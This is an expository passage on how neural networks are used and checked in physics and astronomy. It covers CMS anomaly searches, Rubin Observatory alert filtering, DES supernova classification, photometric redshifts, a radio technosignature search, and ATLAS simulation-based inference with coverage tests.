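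CMS checked for false excesses in a control region and in simulated data without a signal, and found none. The simulated sample was equivalent to only about 27 inverse femtobarns, a fifth of the real data. A sculpting effect large enough to cause a 3.2 sigma excess in the full data would typically appear in the simulated sample as a 1.4 sigma excess, too small to distinguish from a chance fluctuation.

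### Limits that depend on the signal

If there is no signal in the window, a CWoLa classifier learns only random differences between the samples. CMS found that it then keeps about 1% to 5% of the signal events later passed through it, no better than its rate for background. When the training data contain plenty of signal, it keeps 20% to 50%. The efficiency ε therefore depends on n, the number of signal events in the data. To turn a limit of N selected events into a limit on n, the team has to solve

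n × ε(n) = N.

Suppose the mass spectrum allows at most 50 selected signal events. A team that assumed an efficiency of 40%, measured with a strong signal, would exclude any particle that produced more than 125 events. But with 125 signal events in the data, the classifier might select only 20% of them, or 25, well below the 50 allowed. If the efficiency rises to 25% at 200 events, the correct limit is 200. The team's limit would be 1.6 times too strong, and it could exclude a real particle.

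CMS measures ε(n) by adding simulated signal events to the real data and retraining the classifiers. Without retraining, the test would measure a classifier that had never seen the signal. CMS repeats the procedure five times at each of several signal strengths, using different events each time, and takes the average as the result and the spread as an uncertainty. As in the gravitational-wave searches, the background is real but the added signal is simulated, so differences between real and simulated jet structure contribute a further 10% to 25% to the uncertainty on the efficiency.

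The procedure assumes that the data contain no signal to begin with. If the same particle is already there, the classifier has more examples than the team thinks, and the estimated efficiency is too high. A different particle can sometimes make the estimate too low. In simulations, CMS found that this bias was less than about 20% for existing signals of up to about 3 sigma, and that the limits still had proper coverage. The largest excess in the data was 2.9 sigma, just inside the tested range.

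A classifier trained without the search data has a fixed efficiency, which makes limits simpler to set. CMS used one in *Search for resonances decaying to an anomalous jet and a Higgs boson* (2025), where an autoencoder trained on simulated ordinary jets picks out the unusual jet. Its threshold keeps about 85% of the main simulated signal and 30% of background jets. CMS corrected this efficiency using real jets, with an uncertainty of 10% to 20%, and found no significant excess. The simpler method has a weaker selection, which improves the significance by a factor of only about 1.6.

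### Choosing a detector without a known signal

Physicists usually tune a classifier on a simulated signal, but that would bias an anomaly search towards the signals they already have in mind. Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues (2025), in *How to pick the best anomaly detector?*, propose a score called ARGOS that needs only the data and a sample of expected background, the template:

ARGOS = ε_window/√ε_template − √ε_template.

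Each ε is the share of events that pass the selection. If 1.2% of the window and 1% of the template pass, ARGOS is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. When the template is perfect, the score equals

f × (ε_S/√ε_B − √ε_B),

where ε_S and ε_B are the shares of signal and background kept. The signal fraction f is unknown, but it is the same for every detector applied to the same data. At a fixed background rate, the detector with the highest ARGOS is therefore the one that improves the significance most. Random fluctuations make the ranking less certain when there are few signal events.

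ARGOS can be used to choose the best stages of a network's training. In tests on simulated jet pairs with a hidden signal, CWoLa Hunting needed about 900 signal events to improve significance tenfold when the stages were chosen by the usual training loss, and about 600 when they were chosen by ARGOS. The usual loss averages over all events, nearly all of them background, whereas ARGOS depends on the few with the highest scores.

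An imperfect template can make ARGOS favor a poor detector over a good one, because ARGOS rises whenever a detector selects a larger fraction of events from the window than from the template, whatever the reason. If the signal fraction is only 0.05%, a good detector that improves the significance tenfold has an ARGOS of about 0.005. A poor detector that has only found a 10% error in the template, and so selects 1.1% of the window and 1% of the template, has an ARGOS of 0.01 and ranks higher.

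In the tests, CWoLa Hunting sculpted the mass spectrum more than CATHODE did, and choosing its network with ARGOS made the sculpting worse. Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues argue that a separate test sample removes the bias from random fluctuations, and that properly estimating the template's error can prevent the false discoveries it would cause. They also warn that using ARGOS to choose input variables favours the ones the template describes worst, and they leave that problem to future work.

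## Classifying objects in sky surveys

If a collider team doubts its background estimate, it can record more collisions under conditions it chooses. Astronomers have only one sky and, as Cruz-Martinez and colleagues note, cannot run controlled experiments on it. Gravitational-wave and neutrino astronomers work around this limit by shifting or scrambling their data, but rearranging a telescope's images would not produce a sample of exploding stars free of other objects that look like them.

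Astronomers' training labels are also unrepresentative. Astronomers can identify an object and measure its distance most reliably by spreading its light into a spectrum. This takes much more light than taking an image through a coloured filter, so most objects with spectra are bright, and bright objects tend to be nearby. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which larger numbers mean fainter objects and one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. A telescope needs about 16 times as long to collect the same light from an object three magnitudes fainter. A network trained mostly on bright objects therefore has to classify faint ones, which may differ in other ways too.

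### Filtering alerts

Survey telescopes find changes in the sky by subtracting an older template image from each new image. The difference shows supernovae and asteroids, but also artefacts, for example where the two images were badly aligned. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey in California, uses machine learning to score whether its alerts are real detections or artefacts. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile does the same on a larger scale.

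Rubin Observatory sent out its first 800,000 public alerts on the night of 24 February 2026. On 30 June it announced the official start of its ten-year survey, with as many as seven million alerts a night. The stream was still running on 21 November, the date of the latest alerts used in the search in *Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data* (2026).

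*Performance of Machine-Learned Reliability Scoring for Image Differencing* (Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubin's classifier, a small convolutional network, which is a type designed for images. The network takes three cutouts of 51 by 51 pixels, from the template, the new image and the difference between them, and outputs a reliability score between 0 and 1. According to Rubin Observatory's *Filtering and Reliability Scoring*, the system drops detections that score below 0.5 before it sends alerts.

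The network's job is therefore similar to a collider trigger's, except that the observatory keeps the images. Astronomers can look for missed objects later, but they cannot take a spectrum of a supernova that has faded.

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, Rubin requires the filter to pass more than 90% of real sources (completeness) and more than 95% of the detections it passes to be real (purity). If 1,000 real sources arrive with 9,000 artefacts, a filter that keeps 900 of the real sources can let through only about 47 artefacts, or one in 190, to meet the purity requirement.

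Both figures are averages over the whole survey, so a filter can meet the requirement and still fail for one kind of object. If supernovae near the centres of galaxies made up 5% of real sources and the network rejected every one, completeness could still be 95%.

Astronomers measure completeness by adding artificial sources to real images and counting how many the normal software finds. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) reports that, in tests on early Rubin data, the subtraction step detected more than 95% of injected sources with a signal-to-noise ratio above 6, and about 99% on average. The classifier runs after that step, so the overall completeness is the product of the two efficiencies. With the 99% average, a classifier that kept 90% of the detected sources would give an overall completeness of about 89%.

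A detection limit measured by injecting test sources into images applies only to objects that resemble those sources. Detection software is less likely to detect a point of light on top of a bright galaxy than one on empty sky. *DETECT* (2026) therefore injects test sources around each target and finds the brightness at which the software recovers 80% of them. A supernova search that used Rubin's general limit for targets in bright galaxies could report that it had ruled out an explosion that the software would probably have missed.

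**Biased labels.** The first version of Rubin's classifier learned from simulated images and injected stars. For the second, volunteers labelled real detections on the citizen-science site Zooniverse, and the team retrained the network on 13,178 of them. Both the volunteers and the experts whose labels were used to check theirs tended to call faint detections artefacts, whatever the source was. As a result, the second version gave lower scores to faint sources, up to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.

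The team set aside 1,647 of the volunteers' labels for testing, but those labels probably have the same bias, so a network that copied it would score well on them. The team found the bias by running the network on injected sources, whose correct label is always "real". They trained the third version on both volunteer labels and injected sources, which reduces the bias.

Rubin used the second version for its public alerts from February until 9 July 2026. If that version kept 50% of real sources at some faint brightness and the third keeps 80%, an astronomer who applied the later figure to the earlier alerts would underestimate the rate of faint explosions by 37.5% and see a false jump in July. Alerts now carry the classifier's version number, so an analyst can use the right efficiency for each period.

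The Rubin community forum thread *Real/bogus classification for variable stars* cites a 2025 talk that gave the real/bogus classifier's accuracy on variable stars as 4%. The reply attributed this to the limits of the training data. The network may have failed because a variable star appears in both the template and the new image, whereas an injected star usually has nothing at its position in the template.

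The later training set has a related weakness. Nearly 80% of its real examples are Solar System objects, and only about 10% are variable objects from the catalogue of the Gaia satellite, which mapped the stars of our galaxy. Almost 60% of its artefacts coincide with Gaia objects, mostly because of bad subtractions. About 85% of the training examples at catalogued positions are therefore artefacts, so a network could become biased towards classifying anything there as an artefact.

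After Rubin's own filter, alerts go to brokers, services that classify them further and pass them on to astronomers. According to *r0b*, part of the documentation for the broker Lasair, Rubin's score is not enough to give supernova astronomers a clean stream. It describes a second classifier that trains directly on the live alerts. Early results for the brokers were uneven. *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026) checked 40 objects thought to be RR Lyrae stars, a type of pulsating star. The broker ALeRCE put 28 in the right broad category and Lasair put 17. Lasair mistook most of the others for active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of galaxies whose black holes are swallowing matter. The sample was small, and ALeRCE had not yet switched on its classifier that uses changes in brightness over time.

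### Classifying supernovae from brightness alone

Cosmologists use type Ia supernovae, which all reach nearly the same peak brightness, to measure distances. The fainter one looks, the farther away it is. In 1998 such measurements showed that the expansion of the Universe is speeding up. Cosmologists call the unknown cause dark energy and describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, which never changes, w is exactly −1.

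The Dark Energy Survey (DES), which used a telescope in Chile, found far more supernovae in five years than astronomers could observe with a spectrograph. *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (Popovic, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the survey classified them. SuperNNova, a recurrent neural network (a type suited to sequences), reads each object's brightness over time in several filters, together with the redshift of its host galaxy. Redshift, the stretching of light by the expansion of the Universe, increases with distance. The network gives the probability that the object is a type Ia supernova. It learned from simulated explosions, including those of collapsing massive stars, the main source of objects mistaken for type Ia.

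The survey's selection still depends on spectra for the redshift of each host galaxy. Of the 2,259 DES objects that had passed the earlier cuts, only 1,710 had a valid redshift. The final sample contains 1,623 likely type Ia supernovae from DES and 197 spectroscopically confirmed nearby ones from older surveys.

**What contamination would do.** Suppose that 5% of the DES sample are impostors that are one magnitude fainter than a type Ia at the same distance. The average brightness shifts by 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 magnitudes. Distance d and magnitude m are related by

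d ∝ 10^(m/5),

so the supernovae appear 10^(0.01) = 1.023 times as far away, an error of 2.3%.

DES supernovae scatter around the best-fitting curve by 0.165 magnitudes. In ten redshift bins of about 162 supernovae each, the statistical error per bin is 0.165/√162, or 0.013 magnitudes. The contamination shift is nearly four times as large. It would change the comparison between near and far supernovae that the measurement depends on, because the nearby ones have spectra and therefore no comparable contamination. An equal shift in every supernova would do no harm, because cosmologists also fit the overall brightness scale. Popovic and colleagues cite an estimate that the case for dark energy that changes over time requires a relative calibration accurate to 0.01 magnitudes.

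DES does not simply average the sample. It uses a method called BEAMS, which allows for both possibilities for each object:

L = P × p(μ | type Ia) + (1 − P) × p(μ | other type).

Here P is the classifier's probability, μ is the measured distance in magnitudes, and the two p terms give the probability of that distance for each kind of object. Suppose P is 0.95 and impostors are on average one magnitude fainter, with a spread of one magnitude. An object one magnitude too faint is six standard deviations from the type Ia curve, so the second term dominates and the object hardly affects the result. An object only 0.3 magnitudes too faint is still about 97% likely to be a type Ia, so it gets almost full weight. The method removes most of the effect of obvious impostors, but moderately faint ones still shift the average.

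The probabilities assigned to the 1,820 supernovae add up to 1,684. If they are accurate, about 136 objects are misclassified. These would all be in the DES sample, making up about 8% of it, because the nearby supernovae have spectra. The figure of 136 is an estimate based on simulation, not a count of known mistakes.

DES estimated how much the classification could affect w by repeating the analysis with different simulated impostors, with real impostors it had observed, and with two other classifiers, SCONE and SNIRF. The table compares one of these tests with the two largest sources of systematic uncertainty, using supernova data alone.

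| Source of uncertainty | Uncertainty on w |
|---|---|
| Dust in the host galaxies | 0.101 |
| Calibration and light-curve model | 0.075 |
| Alternative training samples for SuperNNova | 0.010 |

Classification seems to be a minor problem, since the total uncertainty on w from supernovae alone is about 0.14. The comparison of classifiers is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because SCONE, SNIRF and SuperNNova were trained on the same simulations and could share an error. The tests with other simulations and with real impostors address this more directly.

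### The 2025 recalibration

In 2025, DES supernovae were among the strongest evidence that dark energy changes over time. Researchers combined them with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, which is the oldest light in the Universe, and of a characteristic spacing between galaxies mapped by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). Changing dark energy fit the combined data better than a cosmological constant did, at 4.2 sigma. When Popovic and colleagues recalibrated the supernovae and repeated the analysis, the significance fell to 3.2 sigma.

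The model with changing dark energy has two extra parameters, so chance alone would improve the fit by at least Δχ² with a probability of about

p = e^(−Δχ²/2).

Δχ² fell from 21.0 to 13.5, which raised the p-value from about 1 in 36,000 to 1 in 850. Part of the change came from newer microwave-background data. With those data and the original supernovae, the preference was 4.0 sigma, so the supernova changes lowered it by about 0.8 sigma.

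| Input | What changed | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-calibration of telescopes and filters | New solution, with white dwarf stars as extra standards | No |
| Formula for reddening by dust | Exact formula replaced an approximation in the code | No |
| Weight of the calibration uncertainty | 0.33 instead of 0.3 for each of nine variants | No |
| SALT3, the model of how a supernova's light changes | Retrained with the new calibration | Yes, fitted to observed supernovae without a neural network |
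| Simulations used to correct for selection | Regenerated with the new model | No, but they depend on SALT3 |
| SuperNNova | Same method, run again | Yes, but not a cause of the change |

Popovic and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to the retrained SALT3 and to a change in the effective definition of one DES filter. An earlier calibration had moved a reference filter by 30 ångströms (3 nanometres), and the new calibration restored its published position. Such a small error matters because redder supernovae also look fainter, and cosmologists correct for this by multiplying the measured colour by about 3.1. A colour error of 0.01 magnitudes therefore becomes a distance error of about 0.03 magnitudes. Calibration errors also affect SALT3 itself, because it is trained on supernovae observed through the same filters. The team changed the calibration and SALT3 together, so their separate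 contributions to the shift cannot be determined.

The dust approximation had been in the software since about 2013. It was accurate for dust in our own galaxy but less accurate for the wide range of dust types in the simulations. A developer found it while adding another supernova program to the software and comparing the two versions of the formula. The approximation had also partly hidden the calibration problem. The original supernovae gave a matter density of 0.352 as a share of the Universe's total energy. Correcting the dust formula alone raised this to 0.369, farther from the microwave-background value, and increased the preference for changing dark energy by 0.3 sigma. The recalibration then lowered the density to 0.330.

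The wrong weight was a rounding mistake in an input file, and the team found it while reproducing the original analysis with the current software. Nine variants with a weight of 0.3 contribute 9 × 0.3² = 0.81 of the intended variance, so that part of the uncertainty was too small. DES also requires a closure test on 25 simulated samples, but that test could not detect the dust error if the same program both generated the supernovae and corrected them.

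These corrections don't show that the remaining preference is an error. Popovic and colleagues conclude that calibration alone is very unlikely to explain it, but they calculate odds of only about 5 to 1 in favour of dark energy that changes over time, which they call weak evidence. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) reports that two other supernova collections, Pantheon+ and Union3.1, give preferences of 3.2 and 3.4 sigma after their own reanalyses. The agreement is reassuring, but all three results rely on the same DESI measurements.

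### Estimating galaxy distances from colours

DES could take a spectrum of each supernova's host galaxy because it needed only a few thousand. Surveys that map the distribution of matter use many millions of galaxies, so they estimate most redshifts from colours. These estimates are called photometric redshifts. Redshift stretches a galaxy's light, which moves features in its spectrum from one filter to the next and changes its colours. Astronomers train a network or a simpler method on galaxies with measured redshifts, then apply it to the rest.

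A nearby red galaxy can look like a distant blue one whose light has stretched, so colours do not always determine distance. In such cases, the distance estimate depends on how common each kind of galaxy is in the training sample. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that a sample with too many bright, nearby galaxies introduces a bias that may go unnoticed.

**Effect on lensing.** Matter between us and a distant galaxy bends the galaxy's light and slightly distorts its shape. Cosmologists measure this gravitational lensing to find out how much matter there is, but the strength of the distortion also depends on distance. For a mass at distance D_lens and a galaxy at distance D_source, it is proportional to

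1 − D_lens/D_source,

when both distances allow for the expansion of a flat Universe. For a mass at redshift 0.3, this factor is about 0.37 for galaxies at redshift 0.5 and 0.64 for galaxies at redshift 1.

Suppose that galaxies of one colour are a mixture of those two groups. Galaxies at redshift 1 make up 10% of the training sample but 15% of the whole survey, because distant galaxies are often too faint for a spectrum. The team therefore expects an average factor of 0.395, but the true value is 0.408. The distortions are 3.4% stronger than expected, so the team overestimates the mass by 3.4%. A survey with a statistical error of 1% would report a 3.4 sigma disagreement with the correct theory.

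Astronomers can partly correct the training sample by giving more weight to its faint galaxies, until its distribution of colours and magnitudes matches the survey's. This works only if the galaxies with spectra are typical of all galaxies with the same colour and magnitude. If the spectrograph tends to fail on galaxies at redshift 1, because their clearest features lie outside the wavelengths it can measure, those galaxies will still be under-represented after weighting.

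**Calibration against galaxy clustering.** Another method avoids the need for typical spectra. Galaxies cluster together, so two groups of galaxies at the same distance tend to appear near each other on the sky, while groups at very different distances mostly do not. The calibration has four steps:

1. Astronomers take a reference sample with measured redshifts in the same part of the sky and divide it into thin slices of redshift. The galaxies in it can all be bright.
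2. For each slice, they count the survey galaxies close to reference galaxies and compare the number with that expected for random positions.
3. They correct the excess for how strongly the reference galaxies cluster.
4. The corrected excess in each slice is proportional to the share of survey galaxies at that redshift, so they scale the shares to add up to 100%.

In the example, excesses of 8.5% at redshift 0.5 and 1.5% at redshift 1 would give the correct shares of 85% and 15%, if the two groups of survey galaxies cluster equally strongly. The team would see that its training sample had the wrong mixture and could shift its distribution of redshifts to match.

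The method's main weakness is its assumption that the distant and nearer galaxies cluster equally strongly. If the distant galaxies clustered 1.3 times as strongly as the nearer ones, their excess would be 1.95%, and the method would put their share at 19% instead of 15%. Lensing also adds a small false signal, because nearer matter magnifies the galaxies behind it and changes how many the survey detects near it on the sky. Clustering and weighted spectra have different weaknesses, so a disagreement between them can reveal an error that would be missed using either one alone.

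### Eight radio signals

The search for extraterrestrial technology has no confirmed examples, so any training labels have to be artificial. In *Using anomaly detection to search for technosignatures in Breakthrough Listen observations*, Pardo, Poznanski and colleagues (2025) point out a further difficulty: the best guess is that such a signal would resemble human radio transmissions, which are also the main contaminant.

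*A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars* (Ma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) used more than 480 hours of data from the Green Bank Telescope. The telescope alternates between pointing at a star and pointing away from it, making three scans of each kind. A signal from the star should appear only in the scans pointed at it, while interference from Earth should usually appear in the others too. Ma and colleagues trained an autoencoder on real background data with simulated signals and interference added. A classifier then used the autoencoder's compressed output to decide whether each piece of data contained a signal.

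On simulated test data, the system had an area under the ROC curve of 0.9993. But the search covered about 115 million overlapping pieces of data, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 115,000 false candidates. The system flagged 2.9 million events. Its background examples came from only three of the 1,004 sets of observations, and those three probably did not cover the full variety of interference. About 1% of the sets produced nearly 10% of the flagged events.

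The team discarded the frequencies with the most interference and kept only candidates with a score above 90%, which left 20,515. They examined these by eye and chose eight, from five stars between 30 and 90 light-years away. Two earlier searches had analysed the same stars without finding anything similar.

On 21 May 2022 the team observed all five stars again with the same equipment and ran the same system. It returned 72 events, none of which resembled the original eight. Ma and colleagues concluded that the original signals were not persistent, but drew no firm conclusion about their origin.

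Interference is the more likely explanation. An earlier search of a similar dataset recorded 29 million hits. If only one in a million came from a transmitter on Earth that happened to turn on and off in step with the telescope's movements, about 29 would pass the test. The new observations cannot exclude a source that transmits only occasionally. If each star's transmitter were on 10% of the time, all five observations would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). But the team has no estimate of how many signals from interference alone would pass the test, so no one can calculate the statistical significance of the eight signals.

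The system could also have missed real signals. Its accuracy on simulated signals fell to about 70% when their frequency drifted by 8 hertz per second and to about 35% at 10 hertz per second, because few training examples drifted that fast. Ma and colleagues trained it only on signals present in all three scans of the star and did not test it on shorter signals. If a search of this kind found nothing, that would therefore be little evidence against fast-drifting or intermittent transmitters.

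## Inferring parameters with neural networks

Most of the networks described so far sort events or objects, and a separate statistical step turns their output into a measurement. In simulation-based inference, a network helps with that step by estimating the physical parameter, or its likelihood, from the data. A mistake in such a network can directly affect the published value.

Suppose θ is the parameter, such as the strength of a signal, and x is the data. To calculate the likelihood p(x|θ) for one particular x, physicists would have to add up every chain of random steps inside the simulation that could have produced it. Simulation-based inference avoids that sum:

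1. The team chooses many values of θ across the plausible range.
2. It simulates data at each value, which gives a large set of pairs (θ, x).
3. It trains a network on the pairs.
4. It gives the trained network the real data.

According to *Sequential SBI for Resonance Searches at the LHC* (2026), the network can learn the likelihood itself, a likelihood ratio, or the posterior, which is the probability distribution of θ given the data. Bayes' theorem defines the posterior as

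p(θ|x) = p(θ) p(x|θ) / p(x),

where the prior p(θ) describes what physicists believed about θ before they saw the data. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, consider posteriors well suited to astronomy, where an event often happens only once but astronomers already know something useful about it. For example, if sources are spread evenly through space, the number at distance d grows as d². Particle physicists have many collisions and often no defensible prior, so they usually prefer likelihood ratios.

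### From a classifier to a likelihood ratio

A classifier can supply the ratio. Suppose a team trains one on equal numbers of events simulated under hypotheses 0 and 1, with probability densities p₀(x) and p₁(x). For events of kind x, the usual training loss is −p₁ log s − p₀ log(1 − s), where s is the classifier's output. Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best possible output:

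p₁ / s = p₀ / (1 − s)

r = p₁ / p₀ = s / (1 − s)

This is the density ratio described in the inventory of learned components. It is exact only for an ideal classifier, and small errors in the classifier's output matter most when the output is near 0 or 1. For example, raising the output from 0.99 to 0.995 raises the ratio from 99 to 199.

Errors also add up across events, because the ratio for a whole dataset is the product of the ratios for its events. If a network made each of 1,000 ratios 1% too high, the logarithm of the product would be too high by about 10, and −2 times that logarithm would shift by about 20. A shift of 1 in that quantity is enough to move a parameter from its best-fit value to the edge of its 68% interval.

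*An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) explains that a histogram analysis avoids this risk. A known formula gives the probability of the count in each bin, so poor training only reduces sensitivity.

### Off-shell Higgs bosons at ATLAS

ATLAS accepted that risk for a measurement in which histograms lose much of the information. Most Higgs bosons have a mass very close to 125 GeV, but quantum mechanics also allows much heavier, short-lived ones, called off-shell. They help physicists measure the Higgs boson's width, the natural spread of its mass. The Standard Model predicts a width of 4.1 MeV, hundreds of times smaller than the detector's resolution. The production rate of ordinary Higgs bosons depends on the width but the off-shell rate does not, so comparing the two gives the width, provided the boson's couplings are the same in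 both cases.

In *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024), the ATLAS Collaboration looked for off-shell Higgs bosons that decay to two Z bosons and then to four electrons or muons. Two gluons can also produce a pair of Z bosons without a Higgs boson, and quantum mechanics makes the two processes partly cancel. The expected number of events from gluons is

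ν(μ) = μS + √μ I + B,

where μ is the signal strength, S is the signal, B is the background, and I is the interference, which is negative. If S were 10, I were −20 and B were 100, the team would expect 100 events for μ = 0, 90 for μ = 1 and 100 again for μ = 4. The count alone could not distinguish no off-shell production from four times the expected amount. The events that separate μ = 0 from μ = 1 also differ from those that separate μ = 1 from μ = 4, so no single histogram is best for every comparison.

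ATLAS trained a separate set of classifiers for each physical process X, to estimate the ratio r_X(x) between its density and that of a fixed reference sample. It then combined them as

p(x|μ) / p_ref(x) = (1/ν(μ)) Σ f_X(μ) ν_X r_X(x),

where ν_X is the expected number of events from process X and f_X(μ) is the known factor by which it changes with μ. The networks do not depend on μ, so ATLAS had to validate only a limited number of fixed classifiers instead of one network's behaviour at every signal strength. The reference was a mixture made mostly of signal processes. The ratios become unstable where the reference has almost no events, so a preliminary network moved events of that kind into a control region, where ATLAS only counted them.

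**Ensembles.** Each classifier used 14 measured quantities and had five layers of 1,000 nodes. ATLAS averaged between 100 and 700 networks per process, and needed the largest ensembles for the processes that differ most from the reference. It also used k-folding with ten folds. The spread between networks gave an uncertainty on μ of less than 0.01. As with any ensemble, this spread doesn't include errors that all the networks share.

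The measurement has 127 nuisance parameters, which ATLAS profiles as in an ordinary fit, but their effects on the shape of the data must be known for each event instead of each bin. ATLAS simulated a process with one parameter shifted up or down by one standard deviation, then trained more classifiers to estimate how much more or less common each event became. A fixed formula interpolates between the shifted and unshifted values, and the fit multiplies the resulting factors for all the parameters.

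Multiplying the effects assumes that they are independent. If two shifts each made an event 10% more common, the formula would give 21% for both together, even if the true figure were 30%. Histogram analyses at the LHC make the same assumption. The method paper proposes testing the intervals on artificial data with several parameters shifted at once, but it would create those data by reweighting events with the same formula, so the test could not reveal an error in the assumption.

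**Checks.** ATLAS tested the trained networks in several ways:

| Check | What ATLAS did | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration curve | Grouped simulated events by predicted ratio and compared each group with the ratio from event counts | Errors that average out within a group |
| Reweighting | Used the ratios to turn events simulated at one signal strength into a sample for another, then compared histograms | Errors in correlations that nobody plotted |
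| Second classifier | Trained a network to tell reweighted events from directly simulated ones, and it could not | Differences too subtle for that network |
| Signal recovery | Fitted artificial datasets over a wide range of known signal strengths | Errors in the simulation |
| Different generator | Replaced the main background, simulated with Sherpa, by a sample from the program Powheg | Errors that both programs share |

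Only the last check tests the networks on a simulation other than the one they were trained on. The fitted signal strength was still correct. ATLAS also compared the distributions of network scores in real data with the predicted distributions and found good agreement.

### How much the neural analysis gained

The new analysis used the same collisions as an earlier ATLAS histogram analysis.

| | Histogram analysis | Neural analysis |
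|---|---|---|
| Expected significance | 0.5 sigma | 1.3 sigma |
| Observed significance | 0.8 sigma | 2.5 sigma |
| Signal strength μ | 0.79 (+1.21, −0.77) | 0.87 (+0.75, −0.54) |
| Higgs boson width, 68% interval, with other channels | 2.1–7.4 MeV | 2.4–7.0 MeV |

The expected significance is the fairer comparison, because the observed significance also depends on chance. If the Standard Model is right, the data would show evidence this strong or stronger about 11% of the time. Combining this result with a second decay channel, which ATLAS did not reanalyse, gives an observed significance of 3.7 sigma. The interval for the width is only about 14% narrower than before.

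Statistical uncertainty dominates the new result, at +0.73 and −0.50 on μ compared with +0.17 and −0.14 from systematic effects. A hidden error would therefore have to be several times larger than the known systematic errors to change the conclusion much. ATLAS notes that the jet measurements among the 14 inputs improve the separation but also make the result sensitive to how well the simulation models jet energies. This sensitivity will matter more as the data grow, though the benefit of neural inference may grow too. In *Unbinning global LHC analyses*, Bahl, Plehn and Schmal (2025) combined four processes that produce pairs of bosons and found that neural inference still outperformed histograms.

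### Testing coverage

To test whether a method's intervals have their stated coverage, a team can draw 1,000 values of θ from the prior, simulate a dataset for each, run the trained network on each dataset and count how many of the 68% intervals contain the true θ. The count should be about 680, with a standard deviation of about 15.

The test can mislead in two ways. It averages over all values of θ, so a method with 90% coverage for half of them and 46% for the other half would pass. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would have perfect coverage. They therefore recommend also measuring how much the network learns from the data.

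Hermans and colleagues tested the common algorithms of the time on seven problems, including particle collisions, gravitational waves and streams of stars disturbed by dark matter. Every algorithm could produce overconfident posteriors, whose intervals are too narrow. The team considered this worse than intervals that are too wide, because an interval that is too narrow can exclude the true value and send research in the wrong direction, while one that is too wide only fails to exclude wrong values. The usual accuracy scores do not distinguish the two errors. In one of the team's examples, a posterior that was too narrow and one that was too wide were scored as equally far from the correct one.

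That result is now five years old, and researchers have developed several remedies. Hermans and colleagues found that averaging several networks raised coverage on average. In 2022 some of the same researchers introduced balanced neural ratio estimation, which adds a term to the training loss that pushes the classifier towards more cautious answers. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that exact posteriors are unattainable but that avoiding overconfidence is a realistic goal. It also notes that newer generative methods came into use after the benchmark, so the 2021 figures do not cover them. Each team therefore still has to test its own network.

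A network that accepts any dataset takes little computation to test. Some methods instead use the observed data to choose which parameter values to simulate next, which concentrates training on the relevant ones. The resulting network is valid only for that observation, so a coverage test has to repeat the simulation and training for every artificial dataset.

### Neyman calibration

The Neyman construction can correct for a network's overconfidence instead of only detecting it. For each value of μ, the team simulates thousands of experiments and calculates q, the statistic from the profile fit, for each one. It finds the threshold that q falls below in 68% of these experiments, and includes μ in the interval if q for the real data is also below it.

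Suppose errors in a network multiply every q by 1.5. With the usual threshold of 1, a nominal 68% interval would contain the true value only 59% of the time. Setting the threshold with the simulated experiments would raise it to 1.5 and restore the 68% coverage.

ATLAS needed this procedure in any case, because the interference gives q two minima and the usual threshold does not apply exactly. In the method paper, it ran 15,000 artificial experiments for each signal strength. A single fit to a few thousand events takes roughly ten minutes, so 15,000 fits would take one processor core more than 100 days. *Finite Asimov Sample Construction in Unbinned Neural Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) cites 10 to 20 processor hours and 100 to 500 gigabytes of memory for each fit to a large simulated sample, and adds that random fluctuations in a finite sample shift the fitted value.

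The calibration also depends partly on the networks it is meant to correct. ATLAS made its artificial experiments by reweighting reference events using learned density ratios, so an error in those ratios could affect both the artificial data and the thresholds. The signal-recovery and reweighting checks are the main protection because they compare the ratios with directly simulated events.

### When the simulator is wrong

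Coverage tests and Neyman calibration both take their artificial data from the simulator, so neither can show that the simulator is wrong. Suppose an experiment measures a quantity θ with a random error of one unit, and the simulator's mean is wrong by half a unit. A network trained on it perfectly will give estimates that are half a unit off. The standard error of an average over n observations is 1/√n, so the mistake becomes more serious as data accumulate:

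| Observations | Offset in standard errors | Coverage of a 68% interval on simulated data | Coverage on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 68% | 62% |
| 4 | 1 | 68% | 48% |
| 16 | 2 | 68% | 16% |
| 100 | 5 | 68% | 0.003% |

The loss of coverage is barely noticeable with one observation, but with 100 the interval almost never contains the true value, even though the network still passes the test on simulated data.

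If someone suspected the offset, adding a nuisance parameter with an uncertainty of half a unit would help. The interval for 100 observations would become about five times wider and, for this offset, would contain the true value 54% of the time. But Dax and colleagues warn that nuisance parameters cannot always describe what is wrong with a simulation, and that having many of them makes the networks harder to train.

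Physicists can look for errors in a simulator by generating new data from the inferred parameters and comparing them with the real data, which is called a posterior predictive check. In the example, this check would miss the error. The shifted estimate of θ exactly compensates for the shifted simulator, so the predicted data match the real data. A second kind of measurement could reveal the error. If another instrument, correctly simulated, also made 100 observations with the same random error, the two estimates of θ would differ by 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.14, a discrepancy of 3.5 sigma.

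Another diagnostic compares the network's internal summary of the real data with its summaries of simulated data. A summary far outside the simulated range is a warning that the network is extrapolating, but a summary inside the range does little to show that the inference is sound. Curve-fitting tests by Haußmann and colleagues showed that a network's stated uncertainty is not a reliable warning either.

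### The spin of the Milky Way's central black hole

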